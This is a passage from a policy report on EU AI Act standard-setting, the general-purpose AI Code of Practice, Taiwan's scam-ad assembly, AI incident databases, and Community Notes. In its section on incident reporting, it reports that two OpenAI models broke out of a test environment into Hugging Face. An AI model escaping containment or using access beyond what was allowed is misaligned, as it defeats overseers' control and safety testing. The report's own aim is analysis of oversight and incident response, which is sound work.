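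Simcoe found that commercial stakes slow down internet standards. We would expect them to delay this committee too, since a detailed requirement could favour one company's methods over another's. The many requests on risk management are consistent with this, but they could equally have come from consumer groups or academics. A proper test would compare the number and kind of objections by the objectors' employers, and nobody outside the committee has that data.

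The Commission argues that companies are the main users of the standards and want the legal certainty they provide. This gives companies a reason to finish the standards quickly. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed that the duties on high-risk AI should start only once the supporting standards and tools were ready, so a company that disliked those duties could have gained time by prolonging the drafting. There is no evidence that any company did so, and most of the delay happened before the proposal.

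Because of the short deadline and the late law, the committee could not have met its first target, whoever had taken part. Those two factors do not explain why drafts kept slipping in 2026, nearly two years after the Act became law. Disagreement and a lack of specialists are more likely causes of that delay, and participation affects both.

### The postponement of the high-risk duties

The late standards contributed to delaying parts of the law. In November 2025, the Commission proposed an amendment as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. The final version, Regulation 2026/1744, gives companies until December 2027 to meet the high-risk duties for uses such as hiring and policing, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, companies have until August 2028, a year later than planned.

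The people harmed by this delay are mostly outside the committee, such as job applicants whom a faulty system rejects. If the duties prevented the same amount of harm each year, a 16-month delay would be worthwhile over the ten years from August 2026 only if the extra time made them about 15% more effective once they applied. Better standards might achieve that, but nobody has measured their effect.

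Participation was not the only cause of the postponement. Harmonised standards are a convenience for companies, and legislators could have let the duties start without them. The Commission also had the power to write its own replacement, called common specifications, although it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage. It said that it might fill the gaps with guidance instead. Its simplification package was also meant to reduce the burden on companies, which is a reason for postponement that has nothing to do with a slow committee. (For general-purpose AI models, the Commission used a separate code of practice.)

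The consequences would have been smaller if less of the law had depended on the committee's timetable. Legislators could have applied simple duties from the original date, such as keeping logs and reporting serious incidents, and left the detailed methods for later. Those duties would also help most in a fast-moving incident, because investigators need the logs and authorities need the reports.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

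Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025, three months before the small drafting group was formed. It argued that large companies dominated the committee and that the Commission had failed to keep the process open and accountable. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the committee's minutes and its working documents, and to make consultants disclose their clients. It also asked for rules on balance and conflicts of interest like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

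In its answer, the Commission accepted that it must disclose harmonised standards once it has published a reference to them. It argued that drafts and minutes have no legal effect before then, and that releasing them would damage the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also rejected the conflict-of-interest rules because they would exclude companies that make AI systems, whose expertise the committee needs.

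In a letter of 30 April, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho replied that the court had not decided whether the public might have an overriding interest in seeing minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

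The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, as set out in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's part in the process. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with that request.

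The inquiry took 16 months from complaint to decision. In that time the quality management standard went through its enquiry, vote, publication and endorsement, so the decision came too late to affect how experts wrote it. The decision could still affect the drafts in progress.

Publishing minutes and affiliations would also be one of the easiest improvements to make. It should take little time, because it gives nobody a veto and adds no round of comments. Some experts might speak less freely, and the standards bodies worry about their income from sales. But the disclosures would let researchers check whether companies dominate the committee and whether corporate objections slowed it.

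### The Commission's October 2026 proposal

The Commission has also proposed changing the general system. It had already been reviewing the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation. *European Commission public consultation on the upcoming revision*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, lists the aims as a process that is faster, more responsive to policy and more inclusive, especially for small firms and startups. Speed and inclusion were also discussed at a March hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, workers and civil society groups, which is summarised in the EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026). *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*, from KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety standards, reported that the revision would form part of a wider "European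 Product Act".

The proposal came out in October. According to the Brussels Times of 7 October 2026, it would cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four and strengthen participation. The European Parliament and national governments still have to agree on it.

Participation and speed may conflict less in this plan than they first appear to, because part of the time saved could come from stages in which stakeholders do very little. For example, standards wait an average of 1.2 years between publication and the Commission's endorsement, but EN 18286 took about three months. If every standard did the same, the average would fall by almost a year, or nearly half of the proposed cut, without removing anyone from a working group. The Commission has already promised to check the remaining AI drafts before their public enquiry, so that legal problems come up earlier.

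The other half would have to come mostly from drafting, where wide participation and speed do conflict. Shorter drafting periods could also help weaker participants. The Commission's evaluation found that the length of the work and the cost of attending were among the main obstacles for the four recognised organisations. A company can pay an engineer to sit on a committee for five years more easily than a consumer group can. Slow procedures can therefore narrow participation, even when wide participation is one reason they are slow.

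## The record of open consultations on AI rules

The AI Act treats companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, separately from makers of high-risk systems. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, too soon for formal standard-setting. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), legislators therefore turned to a code of practice, a voluntary set of detailed commitments that a company can follow to show that it complies with the law.

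The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice followed a penholder procedure, in which 13 independent experts wrote the text and nearly 1,000 participants commented on it. It took 283 days from the opening plenary to the final text, which came out about ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May 2025. The European standards committee JTC 21 took 892 days just to get its first AI Act standard to public enquiry.

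### Four texts in 283 days

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a web page from the drafting period, describes how the code was drafted. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models, appointed the experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. Systemic risks are large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause, such as helping someone build a nuclear weapon.

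Each round had four steps:

1. The experts published a draft.
2. The working groups discussed it online, and participants sent written comments, normally within two weeks.
3. The experts held separate workshops with the companies that build the models, and also met national officials.
4. The experts decided which comments to accept and wrote the next draft.

Most of the dates below come from the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The closing date for the first round is an estimate based on the normal length of two weeks.

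| Text | Published | Days since previous step | Comments closed | Days from then to next text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 45 (from the opening plenary on 30 September) | About 28 November | 21 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 35 | 15 January 2025 | 55 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 82 | 30 March | 102 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | 121 | – | – |

The three comment periods add up to about 60 days, or a fifth of the total time. The experts took longer with each round to produce a new text, although roughly the same people could comment every time. Something other than the number of participants must have slowed the later rounds.

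### Changes from draft to draft

The second draft of the EU AI Act's Code of Practice was twice as long as the first and made concessions in both directions. Laura Caroli compared the two in *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. Companies gained a clause saying that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and assurances that outside testing before release would apply only in limited cases and would not become a form of official approval. But they would have to review their safety plans every six months instead of every year, and tell the authorities how they had acquired the rights to their training data, which copyright holders wanted.

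The second draft also divided risks into two groups. Companies had to assess systemic risks, such as nuclear weapons and loss of human oversight, but only had to consider "additional" risks, which included threats to fundamental rights. This division became the most disputed part of the code.

The third draft moved closer to the companies' positions. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, compares it with confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to national governments. Both companies asked, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to move from the compulsory list to the optional one, and the third draft made that change. The companies had also objected to checking the copyright status of datasets they obtained from others. The third draft replaced the second draft's "due diligence"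 requirement for those datasets with a call for reasonable efforts to obtain information.

The match in timing and content is good evidence that the companies got what they wanted, but weaker evidence that their papers were the cause, because others had made similar arguments. A paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, also called for less prescriptive measures and closer attention to the scope of the Act. The experts may have found some of these arguments convincing on their merits.

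Even after the concessions, industry groups objected to the rules on copyright, transparency and outside risk assessment, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted when the third draft came out. Civil society groups thought the rules were too weak. In 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), they objected that the draft mentioned fundamental rights only for information and did not tell companies to start by investigating them.

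According to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), the final text dropped the two groups of risks and required companies to analyse systematically whether other risks, including those to mental health, were systemic. It also kept outside evaluation for new models with systemic risk, except those similar to models already shown to be safe. Civil society had asked for most of this. But the final text also removed protection for whistleblowers, and it lets companies wait until a model's release to give regulators their full report on its risks.

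Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaigners. Its *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* reports that the final text reflected most of the group's recommendations. The group has an interest in saying so, and some of those recommendations might have been adopted without its help. Other participants' influence is even harder to trace. Carvalho, a researcher, filed a formal request for documents just to find out which civil society groups had taken part and how they had contributed.

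### Complaints about access

Participants did not have equal access to the experts. Companies that build models had separate workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 15 US companies made up nearly half of the reported guest list and that the roughly 350 other organisations could not attend. Its sources said participants never received the workshop minutes, although the Commission had promised to share them.

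Everyone else used the working groups, which had about 300 members each. According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, only ten preselected people could speak at a meeting. Others typed questions into an online form or answered polls. Civil society got its own workshop after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials said only minor changes were still possible.

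Model developers also complained that other participants outnumbered them. *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, published by the industry-backed Disruptive Competition Project, puts them at 4% of participants, which would be about 40 people representing the companies that would have to follow the code. Caroli estimated that industry as a whole made up about 20%. She warned that a code written against the companies would have no legitimacy with them, and that they could refuse to sign it.

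The number of participants is a misleading measure of influence in a penholder procedure, because nobody votes. A company with one seat in a thousand would have more influence than its share suggests if it could discuss a draft privately with its drafters. The workshops were reasonable in themselves, since the companies know which safeguards they can carry out. It would have been fairer to publish the minutes and offer other groups similar meetings from the start.

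The companies and their critics agreed that the process was rushed. The industry site objected that participants had ten days to comment on the first draft and would have to review the second over the Christmas holidays. The European Writers' Council also complained that the procedure was rushed. The short deadlines were harder on small organisations, some of which had only one or two people to follow four working groups. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) records that even people who praised the openness of the process saw its speed and technical difficulty as barriers.

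The Commission's use of outside consultants caused another dispute. It had hired three firms to support the drafting, and they reviewed or summarised written comments before the experts used them, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources. Euronews (2025) reported in June that campaigners were complaining to the European Ombudsman that the consultancies had conflicts of interest. Two of the firms had business ties to large AI companies, and the third had such companies as paying members. There is no evidence that they slanted a summary, but whoever condenses hundreds of comments can affect which ones the experts notice.

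### Causes of the delay

The first two drafts appeared quickly. The Commission had planned to publish the third in the week of 17 February 2025, but it came out 22 days after the start of that week. The plan left 74 days between the third draft and the legal deadline, but the experts took 121 days, or 47 more than planned. These two overruns account for the whole 69-day delay.

The open consultation probably caused little of the delay. The experts had planned for the comment periods, and the last one closed more than a month before the deadline. There was no further open round in the 102 days after it closed. MediaLaws reports that drafting paused because of criticism of the third draft, and that model companies were consulted before the final text.

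Lobbying is a more likely cause, because the code needed the companies' signatures. Meta's chief lobbyist had said that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its participation. Euronews (2025) reported that in April the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter against the code. By late June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) were objecting in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had privileged access to the final stage.

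The timing fits this explanation, but nobody outside the Commission knows how the experts spent those 102 days. Civil society and copyright holders had also criticized the third draft, and the experts would have needed time to reconcile their demands with the companies'. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), says the basic difficulty was that companies, businesses and civil society wanted different solutions in the code.

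Late guidance is a weaker explanation. The Commission published its guidelines on which companies count as providers of general-purpose models on 18 July, eight days after the code, so the experts finished the code without them. Earlier guidance might still have settled some arguments. The delay mainly hurt companies, whose duties began 15 days after the guidelines came out. The Commission responded by promising signatories a year of leniency.

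The final months also damaged trust in the result. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act complained of late removals from the text. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they asked why most companies had reportedly received the full final draft when Parliament had not even been consulted.

### Signatures and the missing revision

Most of the companies that had complained signed the code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 signatories on 1 August, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. Meta refused to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, as well as xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. The list did not include DeepSeek or Alibaba, two large Chinese developers.

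The European Commission's *General FAQ* warns that companies that don't sign the code may face more requests for information and for access to their models. This helps explain why companies accepted a text that their trade associations still called too prescriptive.

In September 2026, the Commission was still publishing the unrevised code of 10 July 2025. The AI Office must review it at least every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2027. Signatories would then decide whether to sign any new version, giving each company another chance to bargain. WITNESS, a human rights group, wants the AI Office to update the code's three chapters separately, which could keep a dispute over copyright from delaying changes to the safety rules.

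Drafters intended the code to serve until formal standards were ready, but the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). In this respect the code resembles ICANN's emergency rules.

The code does cover fast-moving harm, because its signatories commit to reporting serious incidents within set times. An incident in July 2026 raised doubts about how well this works. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. His complaint does not establish that OpenAI missed a deadline.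 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and how they have changed their safety practices.

### Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements

Taiwan consulted a random sample of the public instead of organised groups. In early 2024, scammers were running social media advertisements that used AI-generated videos of well-known people to sell fake investments. The digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers. It then selected about 450 of the volunteers to resemble the wider population.

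The participants met online for one day, 23 March 2024, to discuss how to keep online information reliable. They talked in video rooms of about ten people on a Stanford University platform that managed speaking turns, and they could ask experts questions. Tang has said that they supported verifying advertisers' identities and making platforms liable for victims' losses.

The cabinet approved a bill in May. Parliament passed it as the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act on 12 July, 111 days after the assembly. Large advertising platforms must now verify and disclose who placed and paid for an advertisement, and must remove scams after the authorities notify them. Platforms that break these rules can share liability for the victims' losses.

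The law matches the recommendations closely, but the assembly was probably not the source of all of them. Taiwan had already introduced disclosure rules for online investment advertisements in 2023. The ministry also chose the topic and took part in preparing the bill, so we can't tell what it would have proposed without the assembly.

The assembly may have mattered more as evidence of public support. The president's party had no majority in parliament, and large foreign platforms had reason to oppose the liability rules. A minister who could show that a cross-section of the public wanted those rules was in a stronger position. Similarly, Bunea and Thomson found that open consultations in the EU seemed to strengthen the Commission's bargaining position.

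The evidence on scams since then is encouraging but weak. Tang has said that deepfake scam advertisements largely disappeared from the big platforms in Taiwan, but Tang organised the assembly, and advertisements are only one route to victims. The ministry fined Meta in 2025 for failing to disclose who was behind some advertisements, and reported fraud losses that year still ran to billions of Taiwan dollars a month. The law also placed new duties on banks and telephone companies, so it is difficult to attribute any improvement to the advertising rules, and even harder to attribute it to one day of discussion.

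### The code on labelling AI-generated content

The EU used the penholder procedure again for the AI Act's labelling rules, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers of AI tools must put machine-readable marks in the images, audio, video and text their tools produce. People and firms must clearly label any deepfakes they publish, as well as any AI-generated text they publish on matters of public interest.

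Work on the code of practice for AI-generated content began with a plenary on 5 November 2025, and independent chairs again wrote successive drafts. The European Commission announced the final text on 10 June 2026 in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, also describes it as the work of independent experts.

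The process took 217 days, 66 fewer than the general-purpose code. Companies then had 53 days to prepare before the rules applied, compared with 23 for the general-purpose code. More than 180 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers whose tools were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks.

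The large number of signatures partly reflects who was eligible, since few companies build general-purpose models and many use AI to produce content. The labelling code probably also caused less conflict, because it did not have to decide how companies may use copyrighted work or which dangers they must test for. The AI Office had already run one such process. Any of these differences could have saved time.

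One cannot tell from the signatures whose comments shaped the text. A voluntary code also can do little about scammers, who will not label their own videos. It might help platforms detect fakes automatically if the scammer used a tool whose provider marks its output and the mark survived editing. Taiwan's law addresses the problem more directly because it regulates the platforms that scammers use to reach victims.

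### Comparing the three

| | General-purpose code | Taiwan's assembly | Labelling code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | Nearly 1,000 participants, mostly from organised groups | About 450 members of the public | Organisations that make or use generative AI, and other interested groups |
| Depth | Comments, plus private workshops for model companies | Recommendations to a ministry | Comments |
| Time | 283 days | 1 day of discussion, then 111 days to a law | 217 days |
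| Outcome | Voluntary code with 22 signatories in 2026 | Binding law | Voluntary code with more than 180 signatories |
| Influence on the text | Clear signs for large companies, partial for civil society | Close match with the law, but uncertain cause | Unclear |

In all three cases a small group wrote the text and no participant had a formal veto, which saves time. The experts received 354 written submissions on the first draft of the general-purpose code. At 15 minutes each, one person would need about 89 hours to read them, but 13 experts sharing the work would need about seven hours each. JTC 21's working group had to resolve its 400 requests on risk management together, so it could not have reached an agreement by splitting the work.

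Still, the penholder procedure does not fully explain the speed. In ICANN's work on registration data, interest groups with a firm deadline negotiated their recommendations in 216 days, almost exactly as long as the labelling code took. The staff who then acted as penholders had no firm deadline and needed more than three years.

The two European codes also had deadlines, because the legal duties would start whether or not the text was ready. If the general-purpose code had failed, the Commission could have imposed common rules. Participants therefore could not protect the status quo by refusing to agree. This may have mattered as much as who wrote the text.

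Work on the general-purpose code also slowed down, although the procedure didn't change. The drafters took 21 days to produce the next version after the first comment period and 102 days after the third. They could overrule objections, but they couldn't make a company sign a voluntary code. In the final months, the largest companies' power to refuse worked somewhat like a veto, which slowed progress.

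Some of the code's speed compared with JTC 21 also came from having an easier task. Its drafters had a finished law to work from when they started, unlike the standards committee, and the code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard.

### Participation without influence

A consultation can be fast because the organisers ignore most of what participants say. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "participation paradox", in which civil society groups speak at more and more sessions but have almost no say over agendas or decisions. Its main example is the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where more than 90 countries signed a declaration.

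India had set up working groups and expert groups before the summit, and accredited events that other organisations ran. The summit was open to the public, and its main programme included civil society sessions. Yet these discussions had little connection to the governments' negotiations, and organisers did not admit civil society on the day the prime minister spoke. Hickok and colleagues work for organisations that want a larger role at such summits and held their own event in New Delhi, so they are not neutral. But their criticism is specific, and it applies to consultation that includes many people without giving them much influence.

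The general-purpose code drew similar criticism. MediaLaws argues that the working groups were largely symbolic because their members never helped write the code. Reporters Without Borders left the process. Others feared that their presence would make the code look more legitimate than it was, but stayed because they thought it would be weaker without them.

The changes to the code suggest that this criticism goes too far. The experts stopped dividing risks into two groups after civil society objected, although companies had used the division to make discrimination an optional concern. A purely symbolic consultation would probably not have produced that change. Participants without a vote had some influence, but less than the companies that met the authors privately.

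Consultation does little to improve a decision if nobody considers the comments. During an emergency, even a short consultation of this kind wastes time. It also takes up staff time at small organisations, which may then be less willing to help when officials next need information quickly.

Organisers could publish the comments they receive and explain why they accepted or rejected the main ones, which would make commenters' influence easier to check. If nobody could sue over the quality of these explanations, organisers would avoid the court-driven delays that McGarity described in American rule-making. The general-purpose code had 13 authors and a few hundred submissions, so this work would have added days, compared with the 102 days that passed after the last comments closed.

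## Data on who detects and responds to AI incidents

Most responses to AI incidents are documented only in news reports, unlike the consultations on AI rules, which produced drafts with known dates. Volunteers and international organisations collect these reports in public databases, which researchers have used to study what people and companies do after an AI system causes harm.

### Who acts after an incident

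In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) analysed the 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC Repository, a volunteer-run collection of AI incidents and controversies. They identified ten types of response by reading a sample of 200 incidents, then used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to find the responses in every entry and the group behind each one. On 200 incidents that people had also coded, the model's accuracy was 87% for responses and 79% for groups.

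The table gives the share of all 1,060 incidents in which each response occurred, and in which each group was responsible for it.

| Response | All incidents | AI companies | Regulators and other public bodies | Affected users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51.0% | 46.1% | 0.3% | 0 |
| Investigation | 33.7% | 6.8% | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Lawsuit | 16.6% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
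| Removal of content or product recall | 11.4% | 9.2% | 1.9% | 0 |
| Change to the system's design | 10.6% | 10.3% | 0.8% | 0 |
| Compensation | 6.1% | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Product or feature discontinued | 4.4% | 3.7% | 0.6% | 0 |

Companies carried out most removals, recalls and discontinuations, the responses closest to containment, probably because they usually control the system. Affected users mostly sued or complained in public, so they could pressure a company but rarely stop the harm themselves.

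Xiao and colleagues report that only 304 incidents (29%) drew action from more than one stakeholder group, and conclude that responses to AI harm are fragmented. The figure is hard to interpret. They count 127 incidents with investigations by several groups, but their breakdown of who investigated allows for fewer than 50 such incidents, unless the model failed to identify many of the investigators. News reports also miss private cooperation, such as a researcher warning a company.

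The study did not record when each response happened, so we can't tell whether the 304 incidents took longer to resolve than the other 756. Even with dates, a fair comparison would need incidents of similar difficulty, because a company that withdraws a feature within an hour of a complaint may not need anyone else to act.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* covers more incidents in less detail. It combines 9,705 entries from AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, and represents each entry by one news article. A language model found responses in about 6,900 of the articles and gave each of those articles up to five labels from a list of 32. The most common label was investigation, which applied to about a third of them. Depending on the database, 20–25% reported a restriction on the AI system or its use, and 34–45% reported action by courts, police or regulators.

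These shares probably overstate legal action, since lawsuits make news and engineering fixes often don't. The data usually came from the first article linked to each incident, so they would miss a recall that the company announced a month later. Sorting responses also takes judgment, and two people who labelled the same 300 entries chose identical sets of labels for only 81.

Like the AIAAIC study, the taxonomy has no response times. One label covers both companies that respond only after a long delay and companies that deny responsibility outright, so it can't be used to measure slowness. The taxonomy also doesn't include whether a company carried out the response it announced or whether the response worked.

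### Why rising counts need not mean rising danger

Measuring response times would also require agreement on what an incident is. Sidhu and colleagues list several unsettled questions, including when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. Two databases could therefore record different response times for the same event.

The AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. A database that follows the OECD's definition therefore leaves out some of the fastest and most successful responses, such as when a company pauses a dangerous system before it hurts anyone. Sidhu and colleagues add that AI has no widely used system for recording near misses, although other high-risk fields do.

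Even a consistent count of incidents would not show how dangerous a technology is. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why reports might increase. Each use of the technology may have become riskier, people may be using it more, or observers may have become more likely to report what goes wrong. For example, if a fleet of driverless cars has 10 reported crashes in 1 million miles one year and 20 in 4 million miles the next, reports have doubled but the rate per mile has halved.

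Abraham and colleagues borrowed methods from disease surveillance to separate these effects. They estimated when incidents happened, rather than when the database recorded them, and adjusted for media attention and how much each technology was used. For driverless cars, they measured use by the miles companies report to California's vehicle agency. They had no comparable figures for deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), so they used the popularity of open-source deepfake software on GitHub, a site where developers share code. This is a much weaker measure, since a popular program may have few criminal users.

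The 75 driverless-car incidents in the data had an average reporting delay of 170 days. A few very late reports may have raised this average, and the companies and police involved may have known about the crashes immediately. But a regulator that relied on the database for its first warning would often learn of an incident too late to contain the harm.

Even after adjustment, the data did not give a reliable measure of risk. Abraham and colleagues recommend that expert panels use the statistics to place each type of harm in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid growth to "rare and mitigated". They compare this to how health agencies declared phases of the COVID-19 pandemic from incomplete data. Such a panel could help a government decide where to require reports or audits, but it would be too slow to help with a single fast-moving incident.

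### Finding harms on social media

Experts usually compile lists of AI harms from academic papers and consultations, and revising a list can take months or years. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, tried building one from Reddit, a network of public discussion forums. Most of the team work at Google. They used one of Google's Gemini models for most of the work:

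1. They chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harms in May and June 2026, and collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026.
2. The model filtered these down to 575,000 posts that appeared to describe an AI harm or a fear of one.
3. It summarised each post, extracted short descriptions of the problems, and merged similar descriptions.
4. It organised the most common descriptions into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, and assigned the posts to them.

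The resulting list includes some harms that expert lists overlook, such as grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion, which was the subject of about 8,500 posts. The number of these posts rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Both increases were visible in the data within days.

Rowe and colleagues say that their method cuts the time to detect harms from months to days. They support this claim with examples but did not compare the method with an expert process working on the same harms. They also worked with hindsight, choosing the forums using posts from 2026 and building the categories from the full 18 months. Someone monitoring Reddit in August 2025 would have had neither this selection of forums nor a ready-made category for this kind of grief. OpenAI also knew when it was withdrawing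 the model, so this case is an easier test than a harm with an unknown cause.

The method allows many false alarms to avoid missing new harms. In a check of 50 posts the model had kept, 30% were not about AI harm. If that rate holds for the whole collection, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts don't belong there, although later steps may have made some of them easy to ignore. User frustration was the most common category, at 45% of posts, and much of it was routine complaints about products.

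The data are also biased towards people who post on Reddit, who are younger, more often male and American, and more highly educated than the general population. More than 70% of the posts were about harm to the person posting. Problems that individuals rarely notice, such as concentration of power, did not come up often enough to get their own category. Similarly, a rejected job applicant can't post about screening software if she never learns that it was used.

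### How Community Notes decides

Reddit users can describe a harm without anyone's agreement, but Community Notes, a system on the social network X for adding corrections to misleading posts, requires agreement. Some of the posts it corrects contain AI-generated images or video, although it isn't designed for AI incidents. It provides useful data because X publishes the notes, ratings and dates.

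Volunteers write short notes, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm uses raters' past ratings to place them on a scale that in practice corresponds closely to left and right in politics. It then scores each note on the support that the raters' positions don't predict. X shows the note to everyone only if the score is high enough.

A note may therefore stay hidden despite a hundred favourable ratings from one side, but fewer ratings may be enough to publish it if they come from people who usually disagree with each other. In practice a note needs about ten ratings. The algorithm also scores notes with few ratings cautiously, so even a good note may have to wait. A note's status becomes final after two weeks.

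This rule is demanding, but unlike a consensus rule, it doesn't let any one rater block a note by objecting. It may also improve the quality of the notes X publishes. In one study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, 97% were entirely accurate, although this may be due as much to careful writers as to the rule.

### How long notes take and how many never appear

Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, analysed 1.8 million notes and found that only 11.5% reached the agreement needed for publication. Published notes appeared a median of 15.3 hours after the original post, but the mean was 65.7 hours because some took much longer. Late notes were also less likely to be published.

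Much of the wait is for someone to write a note. For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours for this step and another 7.2 hours for raters to reach a verdict. These figures leave out the 87.9% of notes that never received enough votes for a verdict, so they make agreement look faster than it is.

X withdraws some Community Notes after displaying them, as more ratings arrive. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) followed 437,396 notes and found that X displayed 10.0% of them and later withdrew 30.2% of those, so only about 7% of all the notes appeared and stayed.

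The number of volunteers also matters. *Community Notes* (2025), a study comparing languages, found that in 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, no notes had been rated helpful. In larger communities, the share of notes rated helpful ranged from 5.8% in Polish to 24.3% in Serbian.

A low publication rate isn't always a failure, because some notes are wrong or badly written and others argue that a post needs no correction. About 68% of the posts that Razuvayevskaya and colleagues examined had at least one note arguing against a correction. X never shows these notes publicly, but they still count as unpublished in the publication rate.

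Notes slow the spread of the posts they are attached to, but their late arrival limits the effect. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by X's Community Notes team, cites one study that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note and another that found a 62% reduction in spread. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites figures showing that the median note appears after 18.1 hours, while a post gets half of its reposts in 6.25 hours on average.

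The table combines these figures in a rough calculation, which assumes that reposting halves every 6.25 hours and that a note cuts all later reposts by 46% to 62%.

| Note appears after | Reposts already made | Share of all reposts prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | 41–55% |
| 3 hours | 28% | 33–44% |
| 6.25 hours | 50% | 23–31% |
| 18.1 hours | 87% | 6–8% |

On these assumptions, a typical note prevents less than a tenth of the reposts. Notes would prevent a larger share on posts that keep spreading for days, and they may also help in ways the calculation leaves out, such as persuading authors to delete misleading posts.

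### Whether AI writers shorten the wait

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI programs that write notes, while human volunteers still decide which notes X shows. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of helpful notes has since risen by 86%. In June 2026 the largest AI writer, which X's own team runs, produced 52% of all helpful notes. When it and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, it was first 60% of the time.

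This is good evidence that AI writers have increased the supply of notes and often get there first, but it doesn't show how much sooner the average published note appears. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), an independent test, found no gain in speed. Its AI program wrote 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. Raters from across the political spectrum preferred them to human notes on average, but the AI notes took a median of 7.38 hours to reach helpful status, versus 5.90 hours for human notes.

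The rules at the time help explain this result, because the program had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write a note at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first, and they collected more ratings. X has since given AI writers with good records earlier access to posts, so the result may be out of date.

AI can write notes, but it can't supply the ratings. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of notes waiting for a verdict had fewer than ten ratings. Their program deletes its own weak notes to save volunteers' time. Its notes received only 22% of all ratings but made up more than half of the helpful notes. However, this also means that software increasingly chooses which notes people consider.

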